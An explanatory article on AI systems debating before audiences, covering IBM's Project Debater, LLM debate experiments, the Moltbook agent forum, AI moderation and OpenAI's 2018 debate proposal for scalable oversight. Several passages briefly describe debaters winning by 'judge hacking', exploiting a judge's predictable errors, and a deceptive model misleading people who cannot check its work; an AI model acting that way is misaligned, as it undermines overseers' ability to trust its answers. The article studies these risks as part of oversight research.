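# AI systems debating each other before human audiences

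## What a public debate between AI systems is

A public debate between AI systems is an event in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while people listen and, usually, vote. Nearly all recent cases use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to write replies. Before LLMs were good enough to debate, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for the purpose, argued in front of audiences. Since the company OpenAI proposed the idea in 2018, some researchers have studied debate as a way for people to check AI systems that know more than they do.

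Suppose a town hall holds such a debate on the motion that the city should charge a fee for ambulance calls. Two LLMs speak through synthetic voices. One argues that a fee would cut needless calls and free crews for serious cases. The other replies that poorer residents would hesitate to call, and that some of them would die. Each has three turns, and a staff member cuts off any speech that runs over two minutes. The 200 audience members vote when they arrive and again before they leave. At the start 80 support the fee, and at the end 104 do.

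The two LLMs are the debaters, meaning that each argues for one side. A person can also be a debater. The staff member is the moderator, who sets the question, assigns turns and enforces the rules but doesn't decide the outcome. The people in the seats are the audience. Because they vote, they are also judges, who decide which side is right or argued better. An audience can also watch without judging. Many experiments have no audience, only one person who reads the exchange on a screen and picks a side. Some researchers replace that person with another LLM, called an AI judge.

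### What the debate is for

People set machines to debate for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what counts as success.

When the aim of a debate is to find the right answer to a factual question, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the correct answer. Measuring it requires someone, normally the experimenters, to know that answer independently. The question can still be heated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, deals with factual claims about COVID-19, on which many judges arrive with firm views.

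A judge's prior belief is what they think is true before the debate begins. Counting correct answers after a debate can overstate its effect, because some judges may have been right already. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges for their answer both before and after the debate, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

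The ambulance fee is a different sort of question. The answer depends partly on facts and partly on how a person weighs public money against the risk to a few, and no experimenter has a correct answer to check against. A debate on such a question aims to inform or persuade an audience. The usual measure of persuasion is vote shift, the change in the audience's vote between the start and the end. Open to Debate, an American debate organisation, explains in *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* that the side with the greater percentage change wins its debates. In its example, on whether globalization has undermined America's working class, the share of the live audience against the motion rose from 45% to 61%. The winning side gained an average of 10.3 points across the organisation's debates, according to its published count of decided votes, so the 12 points in the imagined town hall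 would be fairly ordinary.

Vote shift is a crude measure. It is a net figure, so a gain of 16 points can hide a larger number of people who changed their minds in either direction. People can also manipulate it. A supporter of the fee can vote "undecided" at the door and "yes" at the end, and be counted as a convert. Gene Epstein, who organises the Soho Forum debates, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that he believes the vast majority vote sincerely but that gaming the vote is possible.

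An audience may also learn something without changing its mind, so knowledge gained needs its own measure. After one of Project Debater's contests with a human champion, a poll asked which speaker had better enriched the audience's knowledge, and IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that a majority chose the machine. Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, measured learning and persuasion separately. They had an LLM write short debates in the form of Japanese rap battles, one of them on ambulance fees, and asked viewers to list the arguments they knew beforehand and any new ones they had picked up. The viewers listed 254 points before watching and 247 new ones after, though the count of new points includes any that were false. They changed their stated position in 63 of 120 viewings, mostly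 by a small step. The study had only six viewers, all students, and all of them watched the debates, so it's unclear whether a page of written arguments would have done as well.

Debate can also be used to train AI systems. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) described debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals", meaning that the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, which serve as rewards and penalties. The AI researcher Samuel Bowman gave a simple example in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023). If the judge is 75% confident that debater A's answer is correct, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. Over many debates, this pushes both towards whatever wins. This use of debate doesn't need an audience, and its success is measured by the quality of the trained system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)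 evaluates debate mainly as a way of labelling answers for training, rather than as help for a person.

A debate can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. If 60 of 100 audience members have the right answer to a factual question before a debate and 45 have it afterward, the debater on the false side has won by 15 points, and the audience's accuracy has fallen by the same amount. A judge who is usually accurate can also be unsuitable for training. If a judge is right nine times in ten but always errs in the same way, such as by trusting precise-looking statistics too much, training may teach the debaters to supply such statistics. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right.

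Much of the experimental work was not designed for public events, which affects how well its results apply to them. Bowman said he did not expect debate to become a widespread product for ordinary users. He pictured a small group of heavily trained judges working on factual questions with two possible answers. The 2018 proposal had a wider scope, and OpenAI said researchers still had to test debate on value-laden questions, where human biases play a role.

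### How researchers test debate

This research is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Bowman's example was a model that proposes drug candidates for a new disease. If nobody can tell whether the proposal is sound, it is of little use, and a deceptive model could easily mislead people. Debate is one proposed remedy, in which an opponent with the same knowledge points out flaws that the judge would have missed. This should favour the truth if lies are easier to refute than to tell.

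To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. Its consultant argued for the correct answer half the time and could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount of text in each round. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), ordinary use of a chatbot has much the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But nobody instructs an ordinary chatbot to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so debate may look better compared with consultancy than it would compared with an adviser that was trying to help.

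Experimenters also need judges who know less than the debaters, on questions whose answers the experimenters can check. The hidden-text setting provides both, because the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories, so judges could hardly guess the answers from general knowledge. In each round, the debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story. The town hall audience, by contrast, already knows something about ambulances and could look up the rest.

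### Machines that run the discussion

An AI system can take part in a debate without arguing in it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for AI in group discussion. A moderating system enforces the rules, for instance by filtering abuse or stopping digressions. A facilitating system keeps the discussion going and prompts quieter members. A mediating system rephrases what people say to reduce friction. Only a debating system contributes its own arguments or challenges.

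Many members of the public have already used systems that moderate or facilitate discussion. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform manages the speaking queue and agenda for small groups on video, and privately nudges people who have said little. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). In a smaller experiment, described in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the right candidate from several. With an LLM facilitating, 26 of 46 groups succeeded, compared with 15 of 46 without one. IBM's software has also done this kind of work, sorting public comments into key points for a televised debate with a human host (Fortune, 2020).

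In all of these cases, people do the arguing. The results are encouraging for the use of AI to moderate public discussion, but they are not evidence that audiences benefit from hearing two AI systems argue. A debate also needs a motion and opposing sides, so not every conversation between chatbots is one. In September 2026, the broadcaster Zev Shalev put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on a live show, where they answered his questions and responded to each other. Shalev (2026), in *Three AI’s Reveal Why AI Could End Humanity and Whose to Blame*, calls it a panel, which seems the right word.

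### Two objections

Many people's first reaction to the idea is that humans could not keep up. *Future Debates* (2016), a contribution to a debate about whether AI will benefit society, says that people can communicate at most 60 bits per second by talking or reading, while computers exchange gigabits. One gigabit per second is about 17 million times faster. These figures measure raw data rather than argument, but two LLMs left to themselves could still produce many pages while the audience listened to one opening statement.

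Length makes a debate harder for an audience to judge. Bowman thinks that a successful case will often be close to a proof, that such debates could become very long, and that the method fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. More time would not help an audience with an obfuscated argument, which has many steps and an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find.

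Organisers seem to face a dilemma. If the AI systems argue in full, the audience cannot follow the debate and its vote means little, but shortening the debate enough for people to follow may remove the reasoning that made the systems worth hearing. Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words a turn to keep human judges attentive. With three turns each, the two sides had at most 600 words in total.

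The other objection is that machines have no opinions to defend. When a paramedic with twenty years on the job speaks against the ambulance fee, her conviction is itself evidence. She has reasons for it that she may not be able to put into words, and she will have to face her colleagues afterwards. An LLM argues against the fee because somebody told it to. It would argue for the fee just as fluently if one line of its instructions were changed, and it would face no consequences for doing so.

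The way people set up these debates gives the objection some support. Carro and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and assigned each a statement to defend. They also told the debaters to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared one. In *Manufacturing debate* (2024), a blogger describes copying messages between ChatGPT and Claude. Those older models agreed about everything, and the blogger had to give them opposing roles to get anything like an argument.

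Human experience supports this. An audience member at Bowman's talk remarked that people who want the truth don't usually ask someone to defend a claim he doesn't believe; in scientific peer review, the author believes the claim and the reviewer looks for faults in it. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding from social psychology, that people appointed as devil's advocates often hold no real dissenting view. If the systems disagree only because the organisers told them to, the people at the town hall learn only that a case can be made for each side, which they probably already knew. Two copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so both may miss the consideration that should have settled the question.

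## Debating machines before live audiences

To limit the advantage of machine speed, IBM gave Project Debater the same speaking time as its human opponents. The system could search about 400 million newspaper articles, but it had ten minutes in total to speak on stage. Its debates in 2018 and 2019 are the main record of a machine arguing before a voting audience, although its opponents were people. LLMs have since debated each other in public for very little money, mostly without anyone voting on the result.

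### Project Debater on stage

IBM started the project in 2012 and first showed it to the public with two debates in San Francisco on 18 June 2018. Noa Ovadia, the 2016 Israeli national champion, argued against subsidising space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater, argued against increasing the use of telemedicine. The machine supported both motions. Each speaker had four minutes to open, four for rebuttal and two to close. IBM represented the system with a black obelisk about the height of a person, according to *IBM’s Jeopardy-Winning AI Is Now Ready to Debate You* (Kelleher, 2018). Kelleher thought that the system presented plenty of evidence in a short time, but that its answers sometimes rambled and its delivery sometimes fell flat.

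The organisers chose both motions from a curated list "to ensure a meaningful debate", according to IBM Research. Only a few dozen people were in the audience. Ovadia won her debate by moving two of them to her side, and the machine won the other by moving nine. The advisory firm Cutter reports that the audience found both humans more effective speakers than the machine but thought the machine made the stronger argument on telemedicine. A significant number of IBM researchers were in the room, and both opponents had already been working with the project, so these votes are weak evidence of how strangers would respond.

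IBM's researchers treat a later debate as the machine's official debut. On 11 February 2019, at the company's Think conference in San Francisco, it faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships. It argued for the motion "We should subsidize preschool", which both sides learned 15 minutes before they began. John Donvan moderated, and the event followed the format of Intelligence Squared (now called Open to Debate), according to BusinessWorld's *AI takes on debate champion in first public debate*. In his slides, *Project Debater*, project leader Slonim says that his team chose the motion from its test set by judging which motions were likely to produce a meaningful debate, and that nobody intervened once the machine was running.

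*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 79% of the audience supported preschool subsidies before the debate and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Natarajan, who argued against them, gained 17 points, well above the average of 10.3 for winners of Open to Debate's contests.

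Slonim and colleagues point out that 79% of the audience already agreed with the machine before the debate, so it could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over 87%. This limit explains why the machine could not have gained much, but not why its side lost 17 points. A large majority also has more people to lose. If about a quarter of each camp had switched sides regardless of what the speakers said, the final vote would have been roughly 62 to 30, which matches the actual result. The totals alone are therefore compatible with the two speakers having been equally good at changing minds.

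As in 2018, a separate poll asked who had taught the audience more. The machine was named by 58% and Natarajan by 20%, according to Synced (2019). An audience can therefore credit one speaker with teaching it more and still move towards the other. The motion may partly explain this. Synced links Natarajan's gain to his argument that the money would do more good elsewhere. A listener could accept every study on the benefits of preschool and still agree with him, because such studies don't establish what a government should pay for first.

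A sceptic might, with some reason, hesitate to give the knowledge poll too much weight. People named the speaker they thought had taught them more, but nobody checked what they had learned. Fortune (2019) describes the audience as journalists, tech industry insiders and software engineers at IBM's own conference. They may have been readier than most people to admire the machine. Outside experts were also impressed, but with reservations. In Scientific American, Stetka quotes the computer scientist Chris Reed, who was in the audience and had no part in the research. Reed called the project a "tour de force of innovative engineering" but the stage performance "far from perfect".

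On 21 November 2019, IBM's machine argued both sides of the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. The Cambridge Union, a 200-year-old student debating society, held the event in association with IBM Research. Kahn (2019) reports in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* that people had submitted more than 1,100 arguments through a website in the preceding week. The software classified 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded others as irrelevant, including obscenities and racist remarks. It then reduced each side's arguments to five themes and found a few sentences to support each theme. A synthetic voice delivered the opening case for both sides before two teams of people took over.

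The machine contributed two summaries, side by side, and people gave the rebuttals, so the Associated Press (2019) was generous in describing the machine as "being pitted against itself, at least in the first round". One summary mistakenly offered a point about bias as an argument in favour of AI. The arrangement gave the public an unusual role, since anyone who had sent in an argument could hear it, in some form, in one of the opening speeches.

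At the end, the audience of 300 voted 52.1% against the motion. Kahn gives no opening vote, so the figure can't show whether opinion shifted. The vote also followed speeches by Natarajan, the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and others, so there is no way to separate the machine's influence from theirs. The machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, who argued for the motion, said his personal view was that AI can do "tremendous good". Debaters commonly defended positions somewhat different from their own before machines took part.

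### How Project Debater built a speech

Project Debater's designers split the work into smaller tasks and built a component for each, whereas ChatGPT uses one model to produce all its text.

Well before any debate, the system split its 400 million articles into about ten billion sentences and indexed them by their words and by the concepts and names they mentioned. Once it had a motion, it first searched this index for sentences that looked like arguments. *Advances in Debating Technologies*, a tutorial by Slonim and colleagues (2021), shows one of the system's search patterns, which matches a word such as "research", followed by "that", the topic, and a word with a positive or negative connotation. For a motion on banning gambling, the pattern finds a sentence in which researchers warn that gambling is a public health issue.

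Many sentences fit such a pattern without supporting anything, so a neural network ranked the results. If the motion is that blood donation should be mandatory, a study that found a lower risk of heart attacks among donors is evidence for it. A statistic that students give 80% of the blood in one country is on topic but supports neither side.

The system then had to work out which side each sentence favoured, which can be hard. The tutorial gives the example "Government intervention is important for safeguarding against monopoly formation". This sentence is positive about government intervention, which conflicts with the free market, so it supports the opposition on the motion "We should embrace the free market". A program must identify what the sentence is about, whether it is for or against that subject, and how the subject relates to the one in the motion. The 2019 version used a piece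 of evidence only if two separate methods agreed. If the system gets the side wrong, it makes an argument for its opponent, which is more or less what happened with the point about bias at Cambridge.

IBM's team supplemented the newspaper material with a store of general arguments that people had written or edited by hand. If a motion proposed banning something, for instance, the system could use the stored argument that bans create black markets. The store also held quotations, analogies, and ways to frame a debate at the start and end of a speech.

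Before its opponent spoke, the system listed claims the opponent might make and prepared a rebuttal to each. It drew these claims from the newspaper search, the store of general arguments and, for some motions, a public database of debate topics. During the opponent's speech, software transcribed the audio and checked which of the listed claims had come up, and the system used the matching rebuttals. It also had stock replies for certain loaded words, such as "harmful". IBM Research described the result as the machine's "own, unscripted reasoning". The exchange was unscripted, but the machine could mostly answer only claims it had listed beforehand, so an original argument would have got a general reply or none.

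To assemble the speech, the system removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by similarity and gave each group a theme, such as poverty. It then chose the best groups, smoothed the wording and filled in a template paragraph by paragraph. A speech synthesiser read out the result. The greeting to the opponent was scripted, as IBM told the audience.

Across 78 motions, arguments from newspapers made up 41.8% of the machine's words, the store of general arguments 27.0%, stock phrases 17.6%, and rebuttal less than 14%. People had written or edited the general arguments and stock phrases, about 45% of the total, but a program decided when to use them.

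Because the system had so many parts, one wrong step could spoil a speech. Slonim gives examples that the team collected. One component, which suggested alternatives to the topic, worked well for surrogacy, where it proposed adoption. But for global warming it proposed global cooling, and for suicide, homicide. On the motion that artificial insemination should become more common, the speech included arguments about livestock.

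### How good the speeches were

Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater outside the three public debates. They compared opening speeches on the same 78 motions from nine sources, including human experts, Project Debater, and GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI that the team had trained further on debate speeches. Fifteen paid reviewers read each speech without knowing its source and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech. Project Debater scored well above every other automatic method and close to the human experts, though still significantly below them.

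In another test, twenty reviewers read a longer exchange: an opening speech by the machine, a speech against the motion by a human expert, and a second speech by the machine. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the machine had performed decently. The average rating was above neutral on 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 out of 5 on 50 (64%).

This evidence covers a much wider range of topics than the stage debates, but the machine's task was easier because nobody attacked its arguments. It responded to a human expert's speech, which had been recorded earlier as a reply to another human. The reviewers also read the speeches as text and had to imagine that they were in an audience. The team acknowledges most of these limitations. In its analysis of 36 further motions, the weakest performances averaged 793 words and the strongest 1,496, because the system's strict filters sometimes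 left it with little material.

Slonim and colleagues thought that a single model was unlikely to be able to do all this. That seemed reasonable when the alternative was GPT-2, but it is no longer true. Their argument about the role of the audience has held up better. A chess program can win with moves that no person understands, but they considered this implausible in a debate because the human audience decides who wins. If they are right, competing for votes gives a debater a reason to make arguments that people can follow, however fast it is. The argument that people follow most easily may still be wrong.

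### LLMs against each other

By 2026, one person could set up a debate between two LLMs in an afternoon. The statistician and blogger Kaiser Fung spent an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, building an app in which Claude and ChatGPT argue on any topic he picks. Fung (2026), in *Fun with AI*, names the models "Dario" and "Altman" after their makers' chief executives. A random draw decides which model argues for the motion, and either side may concede in any round.

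Claude drew the side in favour of the motion that Canada should become the 51st state of the United States. Both models made jokes. Claude described Canada as Wisconsin with health care and better manners, and ChatGPT replied with a line about Quebec as Wyoming with poutine. ChatGPT conceded in round 10. The debate cost 4.4 cents for Claude and 4.2 cents for ChatGPT.

Fung chose the question, the app assigned the turns, and nobody voted. The app recorded Claude as the winner because ChatGPT conceded. Claude may have argued better, or ChatGPT may concede more readily when the instructions repeatedly include that option. ChatGPT was also defending the position that most Canadians would presumably take. The app recorded a price of 8.6 cents for the debate, so Fung could run the motion 100 times for under nine dollars, swapping the sides half the time, to find out whether the concessions depend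 on the model or the position. He built the app for entertainment and makes no further claims for it. In another debate, on hamburgers against hot dogs, ChatGPT missed two rounds, and Claude remarked that it was arguing with itself.

About a thousand people watched Shalev's panel of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on his show Narativ on the evening of 14 September 2026. He asked them about the week's news, including a resignation at Anthropic and calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down. Viewers added questions in the chat. Shalev reports no vote and no measure of what anyone learned, and his is the only account of the evening.

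The three systems had no sides to defend, and they agreed on the main questions. All three rejected self-regulation by AI companies for now, and when asked to reduce the hour to one point, all three answered "human accountability". This agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right than three independent answers would be, because the models learned from much the same kinds of text and each could read what the others had just written.

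Another difficulty was that the systems were discussing the companies that had built them. When Shalev asked Claude whether it protected its own interests, it answered "Yes, sometimes", and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether such a statement amounts to candour depends on what these systems can mean by anything they say. A debate about AI regulation between products of AI companies has interested parties on both sides, and organisers should tell the audience this at the start.

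### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed at first to be the purest example of machines arguing in public. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents may post. These agents are LLM programs that act on an owner's behalf, on their own schedule. The homepage says "Humans welcome to observe", as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete.

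People had a large influence on how the agents behaved. At a minimum, an owner sets up each agent with text files that describe its personality, its beliefs and the topics it should take up. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares such an agent to "a programmable persona" rather than an independent actor. The agents also follow instructions from the forum, Moltbook. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that, by default, an agent wakes every 30 minutes, downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it.

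Owners can also step in and tell an agent to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how often this happened from the timing of posts. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who intervenes will make the intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that posts three times an hour apart and then waits 13 hours before posting again scores above 1. Li classed the 15.3% of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

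Those percentages are less exact than they look. They cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of nearly 56,000 in the data. An agent that checks the forum every half hour but posts only when something matches its instructions could also look irregular without any human involvement. Li's best check used a security breach that took the forum offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners wrote the posts. Li found no significant relationship between timing and signs of human prompting in the text, such as advertising.

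However, other evidence also suggests that people were involved. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that the forum claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post as any agent through the exposed database. Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop". The forum's rules did exclude human users, but people apparently took part anyway. It is unknown how much of the text they wrote themselves.

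The agents also didn't debate much. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They used a trained classifier to judge whether each comment supported or contradicted the post it answered, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and conflict in 0.01%. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Agents can vote on each other's comments, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so the votes carry almost no information about quality. Nobody seems to have measured what human readers thought of the discussions.

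*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month, with slightly different results. Hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, but agents rarely escalated a quarrel with one another and tended to drop out instead. Both findings fit the earlier experience of the blogger who had to assign ChatGPT and Claude opposing roles to get an argument. Without a motion and assigned sides, LLMs mostly make separate points instead of answering each other. This is probably due more to their instructions than to any fixed limit, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour changed whenever the forum changed its checklist.

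### Whether an AI could moderate

If LLMs need a format before they will debate, someone has to supply and enforce it. Donvan did this for IBM, and Shalev did it on his panel while also asking all the questions. Fung used ordinary software instead.

Software already keeps time and order well, and the Stanford platform has managed speaking queues for thousands of people. On the Narativ panel in 2026, Claude twice answered a question meant for Gemini, and Shalev had to tell it to wait its turn. A program could have prevented this by sending each question only to the system it was meant for. On Moltbook, a much larger test, limits built into the forum, such as a cap on the number of posts, changed the agents' behaviour at once. Advice such as "stay on topic" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. An organiser who wants two-minute speeches should therefore cut the text off at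 about 300 words rather than rely on asking the models to be brief.

Dealing with an evasive answer takes more judgment. When Shalev described one of ChatGPT's replies as corporate, ChatGPT responded, "That was a dodge in effect, even if I can't establish a motive." An LLM moderator could probably catch many such evasions, but it might well miss the ones it would have produced itself, which is a good reason not to use the same model as both moderator and debater. Viewers would also have to trust that the moderator pressed both sides equally hard, which they can't easily check.

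The best-known study of an AI system in a comparable role tested the "Habermas Machine", built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked small groups in the UK to write down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the draft they preferred, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge.

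The result is real, but the margin is modest and the human mediators were not professionals. The task is also nearly the opposite of moderating a debate, because the Habermas Machine drafts wording that both sides can accept, while a moderator has to keep the disagreement clear enough for an audience to judge. Its ability to turn many written opinions into one clear text may still be useful before a debate, when somebody has to turn the public's arguments into opening cases, as IBM's software did at Cambridge. But the study tested statements meant for a whole group, so it doesn't show whether people would accept an AI system's summary of their own side as fair.

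I expect organisers to give up choosing the motion last, as most of them already guard that choice closely. IBM selected its motions for the prospect of a good debate, but in February 2019 four-fifths of the audience already agreed with its machine's side. An LLM could propose a hundred motions and flag loaded wording in each. But the choice determines which disagreements are heard, and if a member of staff makes it, people at a town hall can question that person or vote out the council that employs them. For the ambulance debate, it would make sense to let software run the clock and the order of speakers, and to leave the motion and the right to interrupt with the person on stage.

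## The 2018 proposal to let people check AI through debate

On 3 May 2018, about six weeks before Project Debater first appeared in public, OpenAI published a plan by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei for a different kind of debate. They intended it as a way to train AI systems on work that people can't judge directly, rather than as a stage event.

Developers often train an AI system by asking people which of its actions they approve of and rewarding those actions. This works for a simulated robot learning to do a backflip, because anyone can see whether the flip looks right. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey point out that it would have failed for AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, because some of its moves looked wrong to human experts. Yet even an amateur can tell who has won a finished game of Go. The 2018 proposal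 was meant to make other questions work the same way, so that a person could judge a debate without being able to take part in it.

### The protocol

The debate follows a fixed order:

1. A person puts a question to two AI systems.
2. Each system gives an answer.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
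5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

The last step makes the debate a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. If trainers rewarded both systems whenever both seemed honest, the two could earn rewards by ignoring each other's mistakes. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so they stay evenly matched and each faces a stronger opponent as the other improves.

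Unlike Project Debater, which had to defend the side it was given, the debaters in OpenAI's protocol choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which develops the proposal further, predicts that strong debaters would often tie, because whoever disagreed with a true answer would lose. Instead of letting both debaters choose, researchers usually assign one of them a false answer to see whether the honest debater wins.

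### A holiday, move by move

In OpenAI's example, a person wants to know the best place to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska. The person can't check this against every other place on earth. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds convincing because it is warmer. If the debate stopped here, the person would have to choose on first impressions.

Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The person hadn't thought of this, and Bob's answer had assumed, without saying so, that the passport would arrive in time. Alaska now seems to be winning. Bob then says that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which Alice had left out. Bali wins if Alice has no further reply.

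To reach a verdict, the person now only needs to check how long the expedited service takes and whether the trip is more than two weeks away, which is far less work than comparing destinations. But the person relies on Alice to find the best objection to Bali. If the trip is in January and neither debater mentions that this is Bali's rainy season, the person may choose Bali without knowing it.

A debater can also argue that a question has no clear answer. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. OpenAI's researchers wanted judges to reward that answer only if the debater could defend it against an opponent, since otherwise "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to every question.

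### Why one path can be enough

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives another version of the debate, in which one debater objects that Bali is too hot and the other replies that the person prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the second points out that it is January, and Bali wins again.

The possible debates form a tree, which branches at each turn into every statement a debater could make. With only ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million different debates. Ideally, a judge would consider all of them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this ideal as their standard in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They assume that a process that followed every argument to its end, and asked human judges about each one, would give correct answers within its subject area. A debate is supposed to reach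 the same result with a tiny fraction of the work.

One path can represent the whole tree because good debaters look ahead. Alice raises the passport because it seems the most promising objection. If Bob can answer it, Bob could presumably have answered the weaker ones too. Similarly, a single game of Go is evidence of who the better player is, even though almost every possible game goes unplayed. The inference fails with poor debaters because Alice may have overlooked the winning objection.

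The shortcut also needs a rule that a debater has to refute only one of the opponent's claims, so that the debate can follow that claim and drop the rest. Judges of competitive debates, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave arguments unanswered. People may find OpenAI's rule hard to accept. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, a judge may still side with Bob. The rule also works poorly for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. OpenAI's researchers suggested that debaters could state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack only overconfident claims, but they said this needed testing.

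### The complexity result

OpenAI's researchers supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. According to the theorem, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle much harder questions by watching two perfect debaters than by checking one system's answer.

One example in the proposal is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and Bob says the figure is wrong. Alice must then split the range in half and give a figure for each half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 40 rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done only some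 additions and one simple test, without counting any primes. If Alice's original figure was right, Bob has no wrong half to pick, so Alice wins.

A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time judge V such that the answer to a problem instance x is yes exactly when some proof w, of polynomial length, makes V(x, w) = 1. One example is whether a van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. A suitable route may be hard to find, but anyone can add up the distances in a proposed route. Direct judging can solve problems in NP because one system supplies the proof and the judge checks it.

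PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It also has an equivalent definition in terms of games. A problem is in PSPACE if the answer is yes exactly when

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … V(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second, and so on until the judge accepts. The number and length of the statements must be polynomial. NP corresponds to a single statement from Alice, with no reply from Bob. Because the two sides alternate, debates with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

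A single system can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE if the judge may ask random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this result requires a precise mathematical definition of correctness, so it fails when correctness depends on human judgement, which can be consulted but not written out as a formula. They show that competition between two systems restores efficient checking in such cases, which is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer two debaters to one adviser.

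OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Because the result depends on one path, a single error at the end of that path can reverse it. The researchers also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to one inference about concepts the judge has never heard of. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the words, but the researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about that, and they offered no evidence that people can do it.

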